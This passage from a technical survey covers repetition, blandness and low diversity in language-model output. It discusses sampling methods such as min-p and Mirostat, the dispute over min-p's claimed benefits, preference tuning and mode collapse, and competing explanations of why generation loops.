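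*Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen, Baker and colleagues, 2024), which presents min-p, gives the probabilities for the word after "The battle that ensued" in a fantasy story. The table shows them in percent, before and after each cut.

| Next word | Model | Top-k (k = 3) | Top-p (p = 0.9) | Min-p (0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| was | 70.3 | 81.7 | 77.7 | 88.1 |
| lasted | 9.5 | 11.0 | 10.5 | 11.9 |
| between | 6.2 | 7.2 | 6.9 | – |
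| left | 4.5 | – | 5.0 | – |
| would | 3.2 | – | – | – |
| seemed | 0.5 | – | – | – |

Top-p keeps four words, the fewest whose combined probability reaches 90 percent. Min-p keeps only the two words with a probability of at least 7.03 percent, a tenth of the top word's 70.3 percent.

In another of their examples, the model has to predict the next word in a sentence explaining that a rainbow comes from the refraction, reflection and dispersion of light. It gives "light" a probability of 98.3 percent. Top-k with $k = 3$ still keeps three words, although the third has a probability of only 0.1 percent. Top-p and min-p adapt to the distribution and keep only "light".

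Top-p and min-p give different results at high temperatures. At a temperature of 3, the probability of "light" falls to 34.4 percent and the tail grows. Top-p must then keep many poor words to reach 90 percent, and "light" ends up at 38 percent. Min-p keeps only "light" and "sunlight", at 81 and 19 percent. Min-p has this advantage only if the software applies the temperature before cutting the tail. If it cuts the tail first, top-p keeps only "light", whatever the temperature.

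Holtzman and colleagues measured how truncation affects repetition loops and perplexity. They wanted the perplexity to be close to that of human text. The HUSE score combines the model's probabilities with human judgments, and higher is better.

| Text | Perplexity | Ends in a loop | HUSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 12.38 | 0.28% | – |
| Plain sampling | 22.73 | 0.22% | 0.67 |
| Temperature 0.9 | 10.25 | 0.66% | 0.79 |
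| Top-k, k = 40 | 6.88 | 0.78% | 0.19 |
| Top-k, k = 40, temperature 0.7 | 3.48 | 8.86% | 0.08 |
| Top-k, k = 640 | 13.82 | 0.28% | 0.94 |
| Top-p, p = 0.95 | 13.13 | 0.36% | 0.97 |

Top-p is best overall, but top-k with a large $k$ is close behind. The HUSE scores for both were calculated on modified versions of the methods. Truncation gives most tokens a probability of zero, which pushed the scores close to zero, so the researchers mixed in a tenth of the original distribution. Temperature has the clearest effect in the table, where lowering it to 0.7 made top-k loop eleven times as often.

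*Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Finlayson, Koller and colleagues, 2023) later gave a theoretical reason why cutting the tail works. The paper proved that a probability threshold can guarantee that every sampled token has a nonzero probability in real language. This guarantee is modest, because a possible token can still be a poor choice.

### Two traps

Too little randomness leads to loops, and too much leads to nonsense. Basu, Ramachandran and colleagues call these the boredom trap and the confusion trap in *Mirostat* (2020). They used the smallest GPT-2 to generate ten 900-token texts from the same opening at each of several values of $k$ and $p$. With a small $k$ or $p$, the average surprise fell as the text got longer, and repetition increased. With a large $k$ or $p$, the average surprise kept rising and the text became incoherent. At moderate values, the average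 surprise leveled off, as it did in the human continuation.

One of their openings describes how the mathematicians Claude Shannon and Alan Turing met in 1943. With top-p sampling at $p = 0.4$, one continuation averaged 1.5 bits of surprise per token and got stuck on a sentence about a cipher "used by the Kriegsmarine's famous E-2". With $p = 1$, which is plain sampling, the continuation averaged 6.3 bits and moved from an "apparatus of extraterrestrial intelligence" to the Birmingham police and an extradition to Bavaria. The human continuation averaged 5.3 bits.

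Their method, Mirostat, works like a thermostat. The user sets a target surprise $s^*$, and the software keeps a running limit $\mu$ that determines how many tokens remain available. After drawing a token with surprise $s$, it adjusts the limit:

$$\mu \leftarrow \mu - \eta\,(s - s^*)$$

where $\eta$ is a small step size. If the text becomes too predictable, the limit rises and lets in less probable tokens. If it becomes too surprising, the limit falls. In the tests, average surprise reached the target within a few tokens and stayed there. The target still has to be sensible, though. At 1.8 bits, a Mirostat text about Shannon repeated a whole clause about "a group of cryptographers".

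Forty-three people rated texts with different levels of surprise, and they rated those at 3 bits per token highest for fluency, coherence and quality. That corresponds to a perplexity of 8, compared with about 39 for the human text about Shannon and Turing. If the result holds generally, it counts against Holtzman and colleagues' advice to match human perplexity. But it comes from a single opening and a very small model, which may be unable to stay coherent at the level of surprise found in human text.

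Basu and colleagues also found that, for a given model, the amount of repetition depended almost entirely on the text's average surprise and hardly at all on which sampler (top-k, top-p or Mirostat) had produced the text. Repeats of longer phrases nearly disappeared when average surprise was above about 2.5 to 3 bits. This suggests that the samplers are largely different ways of adjusting one quantity. The texts tested were 200 tokens long and came from GPT-2-era models.

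### The dispute over min-p

Nguyen and colleagues make the stronger claim that min-p improves both quality and diversity, especially at high temperatures. Their paper was among the highest-rated submissions to ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. The table gives some of their results for Mistral 7B as percentages of correct answers.

| Test | Temperature | Top-p | Min-p |
|---|---|---|---|
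| School mathematics | 0.7 | 36.09 | 35.18 |
| School mathematics | 1.0 | 27.67 | 30.86 |
| School mathematics | 1.5 | 0.68 | 18.42 |
| Graduate science | 1.0 | 25.00 | 25.89 |
| Graduate science | 3.0 | 0.46 | 24.55 |

The gaps are large at high temperatures, but nobody who wanted correct answers would use them. The science test has four options per question, so random guessing would score about 25 percent. At a temperature of 3, min-p kept the output readable enough to count as an answer, but the answers were no more accurate than random guessing.

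Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025), in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, reanalyzed the evidence and concluded that it does not support the claims for min-p. The original paper had reported human ratings for min-p and top-p but left out those for sampling with temperature alone, a third of the data. Schaeffer and colleagues compared min-p with both alternatives for quality and diversity at three temperatures. Min-p was better at the usual level of significance in five of these 12 comparisons, and in only one after a correction for multiple tests.

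They also objected to how Nguyen and colleagues chose their numbers. For a creative-writing test with an AI judge, the original paper reported the higher of two available scores for min-p (52.01, not 50.14) and the lower of two for top-p (50.07, not 50.43). It also said that 54,000 software repositories used min-p, but that figure came from a text search with many false matches. Nguyen and colleagues have since withdrawn the figure and added the missing ratings.

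Schaeffer and colleagues then reran the mathematics test on a larger set of models, with 31 temperatures and six settings for each truncation method. When every sampler got the same amount of tuning, min-p did about as well as the others. With a different prompt format, it did better than the others for 2 of 12 models.

The two sides are partly answering different questions. Nguyen and colleagues compare samplers at a fixed temperature, arguing that users pick a temperature and keep it. Schaeffer and colleagues compare the best result each sampler can reach. The data are consistent with min-p winning the first comparison and tying the second. A second human study did little to resolve the disagreement. Nguyen and colleagues say it reinforced their findings, but Schaeffer and colleagues point out that min-p outscored the other samplers only under conditions where its own ratings were lower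 than under other conditions.

The critique has limits too. Min-p had the higher average in all 12 comparisons of human ratings, so it may have a small real advantage that 53 raters were too few to confirm. The new benchmark runs covered a single test, and Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that new evidence might change their conclusion. Neither side counted repetition loops, so the dispute matters less to that problem than it might seem.

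### Choosing settings

This research suggests avoiding both too little and too much randomness. Raschka suggests a moderate temperature with a reasonable top-k or top-p cutoff, and warns that more randomness does not fix every problem. Nguyen and colleagues recommend setting min-p between 0.05 and 0.1 and advise against combining it with other truncation methods. Penalties on repeated tokens are a separate tool, and sampling has limits in long chains of thought.

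Raschka also uses greedy decoding as a diagnostic. If a model loops with greedy decoding but usually escapes with moderate sampling, the decoding rule is probably part of the problem. If it loops on many prompts whatever the settings, the cause is more likely the model, its training data or the prompt format.

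## Generic replies in dialogue systems and in current chatbots

The best-known failure of neural chatbots from about 2015 to 2020 was their bland replies. These chatbots were sequence-to-sequence models adapted from machine translation. An encoder network turned the user's message into a list of numbers, and a decoder network used that list to write a reply one word at a time. The models learned from millions of message-reply pairs, often from Twitter or film subtitles, and training raised the probability of each real reply given its message.

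Li, Galley and colleagues (2015), in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, trained a neural conversation model on subtitles. Four stock phrases, including "I don't know" and "Oh my god", made up 32 percent of its replies, yet only 0.45 percent of the training sentences contained "I don't know".

### Why the safe reply wins

A question such as "How old are you?" has dozens of good answers that share the probability. Suppose 60 percent of speakers state their age, spread evenly over 60 ages, and 3 percent say "I don't know". Each age then has a 1 percent probability, so the safe reply, "I don't know", is three times as probable as any one age. Jiwei Li's thesis, *Teaching Machines to Converse* (2020), explains that dull replies are dull in a similar way, while diverse replies differ from one another. The safe reply also fits thousands of other questions,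 so it comes up repeatedly.

Beam search looks for the most probable reply. For the question about age, Li and colleagues' model gave "I don't know" an average log-probability of −0.79 per word and "Twenty-five" −1.64. "Twenty-five" was among the candidates but ranked far lower.

### Subtracting what is probable anyway

Li and colleagues proposed choosing the reply $T$ to a message $S$ that maximizes

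$$\log p(T\,|\,S) - \lambda \log p(T).$$

The second term penalizes replies that are common regardless of the message, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. At $\lambda = 1$ the score is the mutual information of message and reply, which is the logarithm of how many times more probable the reply is after this message than in general.

To continue the example, suppose that "I don't know" makes up 0.5 percent of all replies and "Twenty-five" 0.01 percent. The scores, with natural logarithms, are:

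| Reply | After this question | Overall | λ = 0 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I don't know | 3% | 0.5% | −3.51 | −0.86 | 1.79 |
| Twenty-five | 1% | 0.01% | −4.61 | 0.00 | 4.61 |

The question makes "I don't know" 6 times as probable as usual and "Twenty-five" 100 times as probable as usual. The specific reply scores higher for any $\lambda$ above about 0.28.

In practice, the penalty also fell on ordinary grammatical phrasing, so the model sometimes chose ungrammatical replies. Li and colleagues therefore applied it only to the first few words, which largely determine the rest. They also tried a second version, which follows from Bayes' theorem and replaces the penalty with $p(S\,|\,T)$, the probability of the message given the reply. This probability is low for replies like "I don't know", which give little indication of what the message was. This version needs complete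 replies, so the software first collects candidates with beam search and then re-ranks them.

Both versions raised distinct-1 and distinct-2, the shares of distinct words and word pairs:

| Data | Method | Distinct-1 | Distinct-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter | Standard | 0.023 | 0.107 |
| Twitter | Penalty on first words | 0.033 | 0.175 |
| Twitter | Re-ranking | 0.051 | 0.270 |
| Subtitles | Standard | 0.0056 | 0.0136 |
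| Subtitles | Penalty on first words | 0.0184 | 0.066 |
| Subtitles | Re-ranking | 0.0103 | 0.0303 |

Re-ranking helped less with subtitles, probably because most of the candidates were already dull. *Why are Sequence-to-Sequence Models So Dull?* (2018) describes later methods meant to make the candidate lists more varied.

Crowdworkers preferred the re-ranked Twitter replies to the standard ones by a small margin. They liked an older translation-based system less, even though its distinct-2 was higher, at 0.351. Some of the new replies were more unusual without being better. The penalized model answered "How much time do you have here?" with "Not long enough. Sorry, sir," but it answered "I'm losing my grip" with "I'm the only one in the world."

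### When two bots talk to each other

Chatbots that use the re-ranking method to avoid bland replies can still get stuck in loops. Li, Monroe and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation*, had two copies of such a chatbot talk to each other. In one conversation, both repeated "See you later." In another, one bot kept saying "I don't know what you are talking about" and the other "You don't know what you are saying."

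The researchers then trained the model by reinforcement learning, in which it tries out replies and learns from a numerical reward. The reward was a weighted sum of three parts:

$$r = 0.25\,r_1 + 0.25\,r_2 + 0.5\,r_3$$

- $r_1$ is higher when a turn is unlikely to get any of eight dull replies in response.
- $r_2$ is higher when a bot's turn differs from its own previous turn. It is $-\log\cos(h, h')$, where $h$ and $h'$ are the model's internal representations of the two turns.
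- $r_3$ is higher when the turn fits the conversation, as measured by mutual information.

They counted a conversation as over when a bot gave a dull reply or when two consecutive turns from the same bot shared more than 80 percent of their words. Conversations lasted 2.68 turns on average with the standard model, 3.40 with mutual information and 4.48 with reinforcement learning. The measure is somewhat biased toward the reinforcement-learning model, because its reward penalizes the same kinds of failure. But human judges also preferred that model's five-turn conversations in 72 percent of comparisons, and the mutual-information model's in 12 percent. For single replies, the split was nearly even, at 40 to 36 percent.

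Longer loops still occurred. In one, a bot asked "How old are you?", the other answered "Twelve. What's your name?", and the first said "Daniel." The second bot then asked "How old are you?" and the exchange repeated with the roles reversed. Each bot's turn differed from its previous one, so $r_2$ did not penalize the loop. Li and colleagues attributed the loop to the model's input, which included only the last two turns. With a deterministic decoding rule, the window argument from the previous section applies to whole turns, so once a pair of consecutive turns recurs, the bots repeat the same cycle indefinitely.

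### Specific but still sensible

*What makes a good conversation?* (See et al., 2019) compares two ways of controlling how specific replies are, measuring specificity by how rare the words are. Weighted decoding adds a bonus for rare words while the model writes. Conditional training sorts the training replies into ten levels of rarity and labels each reply with its level, so that the user can later request a particular level.

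When told "Yes, I'm studying law at the moment", See and colleagues' basic model replied "That sounds like a lot of fun!" With a large bonus for rare words, it replied "I majored in practising my spiritual full time philosophy test", and with a larger bonus it produced a string of words from several languages. Conditional training for high specificity gave "That sounds like a rewarding career!", which is sensible but only slightly more specific than the basic model's reply. Controlling repetition, specificity and the number of questions together made the chatbot significantly more engaging to the people who talked to it.

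In *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues at Google (2020) asked crowdworkers whether each reply made sense and, if so, whether it was specific to the conversation. Their Sensibleness and Specificity Average (SSA) is the average of the percentage of replies judged sensible and the percentage judged specific. To show why both questions matter, they built GenericBot, which answers every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok". Crowdworkers judged 70 percent of its replies sensible, compared with 62 percent for the chatbot DialoGPT. But they judged none of GenericBot's replies specific, so its SSA was 35 percent, below DialoGPT's 51 percent.

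The chatbot Meena had 2.6 billion parameters and was trained on 40 billion words of social media conversations. It sampled 20 candidate replies and returned the most probable. In free conversation, the basic version had a sensibleness and specificity average (SSA) of 72 percent, compared with 86 percent for people. When asked "Why do you like the ocean?", Meena gave answers such as "I don't like the ocean. I love the ocean." with beam search, and a story about snorkeling and moving to Hawaii with sampling.

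Li and colleagues argued in 2015 that finding the right objective was better than adding randomness to the wrong one. Meena is evidence against this, because it gave mostly specific replies using ordinary large-scale training and sampling.

Repetition was a separate problem, occurring toward the end of about a third of conversations with the basic version. In one, Meena generated "I'd love to go to Japan too" and later generated nearly the same sentence four times in a row, including in reply to "are you lying to me?" Adiwardana and colleagues added a rule that rejects candidate replies that share long stretches of text with earlier turns. Better sampling settings had already brought the SSA to 74 percent. The rule raised it to 79 percent and seemed to remove most of the repetition.

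### The same answer every time

A bland chatbot gives the same reply to many different questions. A more common problem with current chatbots is that they give nearly the same reply every time someone asks a particular question, even if that reply is detailed and relevant. For example, the messages GPT-6 wrote to cancel dinner were nearly identical.

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, measured how similar language models' answers are, using 100 open-ended requests that people had made to a chatbot. They had 25 models answer each request 50 times, at temperature 1 and top-p 0.9, and compared the answers by their embeddings. For 79 percent of model-request pairs, the average similarity was above 0.8. Between different models, average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from the Qwen family produced the same motto for a self-help page, "Empower Your Journey: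 Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

More randomness in decoding had little effect. With min-p sampling at temperature 2, 61 percent of pairs were still above 0.8. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) found the same pattern in other languages.

These similarities are hard to interpret without a suitable comparison, as Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* Jiang and colleagues gave the similarity of answers to unrelated requests, about 0.1 to 0.2, as a reference. But two answers to the same request share a topic and usually a style, even if their ideas differ. When Schaeffer and colleagues compared answers with different ideas, the median similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32 percent of pairs were above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' figure of 61 percent is two to three times as high, so shared topic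 and style do not explain all of the similarity. In the current version of their paper, Jiang and colleagues say that the unrelated answers only show the scale and are not a matched baseline.

Answers to the request "Write a metaphor about time" show the sameness more directly. Jiang and colleagues described two groups of answers, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues had Claude Fable 5 label what time was compared to in 2,150 answers from 43 of the original study's models. Rivers appeared in 90.2 percent and weaving in 3.3 percent. Rivers also appeared in 80.5 percent of 750 answers from 15 mostly newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. However, Schaeffer and colleagues tested 12 topics, and the answers about time were among the least varied.

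Neither study measured how often people would choose a river, one of the oldest metaphors for time. Schaeffer and colleagues tried a small survey but dropped it because they suspected that language models had written most of the answers. It is therefore unknown how much narrower the models' range of answers is than people's.

### How preference tuning can narrow the answers

Companies usually tune chatbots on people's judgments of which replies are better. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose that people favor familiar text, a tendency they call typicality bias, and that tuning passes it on to the model. They write the reward for reply $y$ to prompt $x$ as

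$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\,|\,x) + \text{noise},$$

where $r_{\text{true}}$ is the reply's real quality, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the base model's probability and $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias. Tuning usually includes a penalty, of strength $\beta$, for moving away from the base model. The best model under this objective gives each reply a probability

$$\pi^*(y\,|\,x) \propto e^{\,r_{\text{true}}(x,y)/\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\,|\,x)^{\gamma},$$

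where the exponent $\gamma$ equals $1 + \alpha/\beta$ and is therefore above 1 whenever the bias exists. Among equally good replies, only the second factor matters. Suppose there are two, and the base model gives one 75 percent and the other 25. With $\gamma = 2$ the split becomes 90 to 10, and with $\gamma = 5$ the first reply has 99.6 percent. Sampling then brings little variety, because the tuned model has almost none left to sample from.

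To test for the bias, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of replies that human raters had judged equally correct. The raters tended to find the reply with the higher base-model probability more helpful, and the estimate of $\alpha$ was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. This supports the hypothesis, but equally correct replies can still differ in quality, and the more predictable one may simply be clearer.

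Training on example answers can also reduce diversity, sometimes more than the preference tuning that follows it. When Zhang and colleagues had successive versions of one model continue poems, the diversity score fell from 45.4 percent for the base model to 20.8 percent after training on example answers, and then to 10.8 percent after preference tuning. Other studies disagree about the effect of training on examples. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work in which it preserved diversity and preference tuning reduced it. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) finds that it can leave a model either too uniform or too varied, depending on the model and the data.

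Specific training examples can also contribute to repetition. According to *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, Hamilton and Mimno traced one model's recurring stories about lighthouses and a character named Elias to 3,053 stories in its post-training data.

### Asking for several answers at once

Zhang and colleagues' remedy, verbalized sampling, is to ask a model for several replies, such as five jokes about coffee, along with their probabilities. The idea is that the most typical response to such a request is a varied set. When they asked a model directly for stories beginning "Without a goodbye," three began with a woman named Elara vanishing from a cold bed. With verbalized sampling, one story was about a friend's email and another about the last star going out.

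The method made creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse by an embedding score. Human raters also noticed a difference, on a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

| Task | One reply per request | A list of replies | Replies with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, nearly all the gain came from asking for a list. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) likewise found that verbalized sampling did about as well as, or slightly worse than, asking for all possible answers.

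Rewording a request can also help, but Jiang and colleagues argue that users shouldn't have to do this and that training should preserve variety by default. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes two training methods meant to do so: DivPO, which favors good but rare replies, and Spectrum Tuning, which trains on varied valid answers. Schaeffer and colleagues note that companies could also reword requests automatically. In their test, among the answers Claude could classify, the strongest rewordings cut the share of the most common idea from 48 to about 35 percent. The effective number of different ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which was not statistically significant.

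## What starts a loop: training data, training objective or language itself

Language models often loop under greedy decoding, even though most of their training text does not. *MixCE* (2023), which proposes a new training method, notes that researchers disagree on the cause. Three of the main explanations are repetition in the training data, the training objective (the quantity that training optimizes), and the way words follow one another in language itself.

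### Repetition in the training data

People repeat words for good reasons. For example, an article about the lobster *Homarus gammarus* has to name it many times. Li, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Repetition In Repetition Out*, argue that loops grow out of this ordinary repetition:

1. Human text contains useful repetition.
2. Training on it teaches a model to predict words partly from their earlier occurrences in the text.
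3. When the model continues its own output, it applies the same habit to its own words, and the repeats build up.

They first tested for a correlation, using five collections of text that included Wikipedia articles, court opinions and web pages. They sorted each collection by seq-rep-2, the share of word pairs that repeat an earlier pair, cut it into six parts of equal length, and trained a small GPT-2 from scratch on each part. With greedy decoding, the models trained on more repetitive parts wrote more repetitive text. But sorting by repetition may also sort by topic or style, so the correlation does not establish that repetitive training data causes repetitive output.

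In their second experiment, Li and colleagues used the complete collections and a method called repetition dropout. For each word pair that occurs more than once in a training text, the method hides all occurrences from the model's attention with a probability of 60 percent. The model still has to predict every word, but it cannot use the hidden ones as context. As a control, they hid the same number of random tokens. The table shows the seq-rep-2 of 128-token greedy continuations, in percent.

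| Training | Wikipedia | Court opinions | Web pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 47.05 | 51.74 | 73.96 |
| Random tokens hidden | 38.33 | 38.82 | 63.43 |
| Repeated pairs hidden | 9.78 | 10.15 | 25.24 |
| Human text | 3.56 | 2.77 | 4.53 |

The effect is large, and the control reproduces only a small part of it. However, repetition dropout worsened perplexity on real Wikipedia text from 21.98 to 28.26. The result is also open to another interpretation. Repetition dropout leaves the repeated words in the data but keeps the model from learning to rely on earlier copies, and a model that is bad at copying would probably loop less, whatever had started the loops.

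Other evidence does connect the data to copying. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, studied induction heads, parts of a model that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and make whatever followed it more likely to come next. They trained small models on text with different amounts of repetition and measured copying, but not loops. The heads became stronger as more passages contained repeated word pairs, and did not form when only 30 percent did.

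Training data can explain where a model learned to repeat, but not, on its own, why the output repeats so much more than the data. A model that imitated its data exactly would repeat word pairs about as often as people do, but the ordinary models in the table repeat them 13 to 19 times as often. Greedy decoding explains part of the gap because it always picks the most likely option, as with the biased coin. Each new copy then makes another one more likely, which adds to the gap.

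Li and colleagues also tested larger models. In Meta's OPT family, repetition fell sharply up to 6.7 billion parameters and then leveled off, and the 66-billion-parameter model still repeated itself a lot. They further trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on sets of instructions and answers, including Alpaca, a general set, and one made of Wikipedia text in the same format.

| Further training | seq-rep-2 of that data | seq-rep-2 of greedy output |
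|---|---|---|
| None | – | 47.79 |
| Alpaca | 5.54 | 15.08 |
| Alpaca and Wikipedia | 9.67 | 41.63 |
| Wikipedia | 10.31 | 54.10 |

The instruction format alone did not prevent repetition. The less repetitive data was associated with less repetitive output, but Alpaca and Wikipedia differ in many other ways.

*One Byte, One Token* (2026), which adapts a current 27-billion-parameter Qwen model to work with bytes, similarly reports that training on 200 clean long passages cut the repetition rate on a long Chinese task from 20 percent to zero. This evidence is weak because such rates come from very few runs. A model that repeats itself 20 percent of the time would still produce ten clean outputs in a row about 11 percent of the time.

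### The training objective

Standard training minimizes

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t} \log p(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1}),$$

where all the tokens come from human text. Nothing in this formula penalizes repetition as such (unlikelihood training adds a term that does). The model also never has to continue its own output during training. Researchers call this mismatch between training and use exposure bias, and the argument that it causes loops runs as follows:

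1. In training, the model predicts each token from human-written text.
2. In use, it predicts each token from text that includes its own mistakes.
3. A mistake makes the text less familiar, which leads to more mistakes and eventually to repetition.

Chiang and Chen (2021), in *Relating Neural Text Degeneration to Exposure Bias*, looked for mistakes that GPT-2 makes before a loop begins, and concluded that exposure bias is probably part of the cause. Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, measured how errors build up. If a model's average error per token is $\varepsilon$ on human text, its total error $E$ over $T$ tokens of its own writing should satisfy

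$$T\varepsilon \le E \le T^2\varepsilon.$$

With an error of 0.01 per token, a 100-token text has a total error of 1 if errors do not build up at all, and 100 in the worst case.

Arora and colleagues had a small GPT-2 continue 20,000 Wikipedia openings, up to a length of 512 tokens. Because the true probabilities of human text are unknown, they used a GPT-2 further trained on Wikipedia as the standard.

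| Decoding | Error above the minimum | seq-rep-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 61% | 0.90 |
| Beam search, 5 candidates | 70% | 0.81 |
| Plain sampling | 39% | 0.19 |

Errors did build up, though the worst case would allow hundreds of times the minimum. This buildup is only loosely linked to repetition. Plain sampling had about two thirds of greedy decoding's excess error but only a fifth of its repetition, and beam search had more excess error than greedy decoding but less repetition.

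*Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) argues that exposure bias is overestimated. If it were serious, a model should write much better after a human-written passage than after one of its own. In the researchers' tests, automatic scores differed by about 1 percent. Crowdworkers' ratings differed by about 1 percent for quality and 3 percent for consistency with the passage. Neither gap grew clearly as the passages lengthened from 20 to 60 tokens. Even when the researchers shuffled the words of the passage, the model's writing improved again as it went on.

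These tests used sampling, which rarely produces loops, so they do not rule out a larger effect with greedy decoding. They show, however, that a model's mistakes do not necessarily compound.

A model can also loop without exposure bias. He and colleagues point out that a model that ignores context and always gives "the" the highest probability has no exposure bias, because earlier mistakes cannot affect it. Riley and Chiang (2022) note in *A Continuum of Generation Tasks for Investigating Length Bias and Degenerate Repetition* that such a model would write "the" forever with greedy decoding.

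Excess repetition can also occur without next-token training. Diffusion language models refine a whole text over many passes instead of writing one token after another. *A Dominant Self-Conditioning Direction Drives Repetition in Unconditional Continuous Diffusion Language Models* (2026) finds that text from one family of these models is more repetitive than human text, and traces this partly to feeding the model's earlier predictions back into it. Correcting that feedback reduced the share of repeated four-token runs from 7.28 to 4.48 percent.

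### Language itself

*A Theoretical Analysis of the Repetition Problem in Text Generation* (Fu, Lam and colleagues, 2020) traces repetition to the fact that many different words lead to the same next word. Generated text soon returns to such a word, and each time it may repeat what followed before. If this is right, even a model that has learned language accurately will tend to loop.

They make this precise with a Markov chain, a simple model in which each word depends only on the one before. Let $B_{ij}$ be the probability that word $j$ follows word $i$. The inflow of word $j$ is the sum of these probabilities over all words $i$. The diagonal entries of the matrix power $B^k$ give the probability of returning to each word after $k$ steps. Repeating a loop of $k$ steps takes $2k$ steps, so Fu and colleagues define the average repetition probability as

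$$R = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \frac{\text{tr}(B^{2k})}{(\zeta n)^k} = \text{tr}\left(B^2(\zeta n I - B^2)^{-1}\right).$$

Here tr is the sum of the diagonal entries, $I$ is the identity matrix, $n$ is the number of words and $\zeta$ is the share of entries in $B$ that are above zero. The product $\zeta n$ is therefore the average number of words that can come next. The second form holds if $\zeta n$ is larger than the absolute value of every eigenvalue of $B^2$.

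Take a language of three words with these probabilities, in percent:

| Current word | and | army | navy | End of text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| and | 0 | 45 | 45 | 10 |
| army | 90 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| navy | 90 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

It produces text such as "army and navy and army". The inflow of "and" is 1.8. Four of the nine entries are above zero, so $\zeta n = 4/3$. The eigenvalues of $B^2$ are 0.81, 0.81 and 0, which gives

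$$R = \frac{2 \times 0.81}{4/3 - 0.81} \approx 3.10.$$

Despite its name, $R$ can exceed 1, so it is not a true probability. If "army" leads to "navy" instead of "and", the highest inflow falls to 1.35 and $R$ to 1.38. With greedy decoding, each word has only one successor, and $R$ becomes infinite as soon as the words form a cycle.

But higher inflow does not always raise $R$. Suppose each of the three words is followed by itself 30 percent of the time and by each of the other two 30 percent of the time. $R$ is then 0.37. If every word is instead followed by "and" 70 percent of the time and by each of the other two words 10 percent of the time, the inflow of "and" rises from 0.9 to 2.1, but $R$ is still 0.37. Fu and colleagues proved only that high inflow can raise an upper limit on $R$.

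A bigger difficulty is that real language models use far more than one previous word. Fu and colleagues extend their result to such models by assuming that the rest of the context changes the probabilities only slightly and at random. But a model that copies from its context systematically raises the probability of words it has already written.

To reduce repetition, the researchers merged frequent pairs such as "involved in" into single tokens. In a model trained on Wikipedia, this reduced the share of text in repeated snippets to 29 percent, compared with 37 percent for top-p sampling and 92 percent for greedy decoding. Human raters saw little difference, scoring the new method 3.40 out of 5 for repetition and top-p 3.38. The researchers' sample text about a battalion repeats the phrase "was involved in Operation Iraqi Freedom" four times.

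### Whether the data account absorbs the others

Li and colleagues argue that remedies based on the other two accounts work mainly because they penalize repetition in the training data. To test this, they applied two remedies only to repeated words, and then only to an equal number of random words. One remedy merges high-inflow pairs, and the other, ScaleGrad, adjusts training to favor words not yet in the text. The table shows results for GPT-2 on Wikipedia, where ordinary training gave a seq-rep-2 of 47.05 percent.

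| Remedy | Share of training words affected | seq-rep-2 of output |
|---|---|---|
| Merging all high-inflow pairs | 31.1% | 41.91 |
| Merging repeated ones only | 8.1% | 43.62 |
| Merging random ones | 8.1% | 52.41 |
| ScaleGrad on all earlier words | 100% | 12.49 |
| ScaleGrad on repeated words only | 19.0% | 17.53 |
| ScaleGrad on random earlier words | 19.0% | 22.97 |

The merging results fit the claim, but merging had little effect to explain. The ScaleGrad results are less clear. When applied to random earlier words, ScaleGrad still achieved 24 of the full method's 35 percentage points of improvement, so repetition in the data is probably not the whole reason it works. Even if all successful remedies weaken copying, copying could sustain loops without starting them. *DharmaOCR* instead attributes degeneration to several interacting factors, including the objective, the model's internal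 representations and the decoding rule.

### Tests that separate the accounts

If the training data determined looping, different models trained on the same data should loop alike. Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*, compared models trained on The Pile, a large public text collection. Each model starts from 96 random pairs of tokens and always adds the most probable next token, given only the last two. The test counts the starts that lead the model to repeat a single token forever.

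This happened for 43 percent of starts with Pythia-160M but only 5 percent with GPT-Neo-125M, a transformer of similar size from the same laboratory. Larger GPT-Neo models reached the newline token from more than half of the starts, as Pythia models often did, but almost never stayed there. The data may influence which token the text reaches, while some other property of the model determines whether it stays there.

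The test is weak evidence about ordinary writing. With a two-token window, every path must eventually cycle, so models that don't settle on one token would enter longer loops, which the test does not count. The single-token endings also disappeared in four of six models when the window grew to 16 tokens. Vera Zúñiga stresses that such a comparison cannot refute Li and colleagues' training experiments.

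The same study tested the language account, which implies that loops form on high-inflow words. In 12 of 13 models, the most common end token was in the top tenth for inflow, but common words tend to have high inflow anyway. Compared with tokens of similar frequency, the end token had unusually high inflow in only one model.

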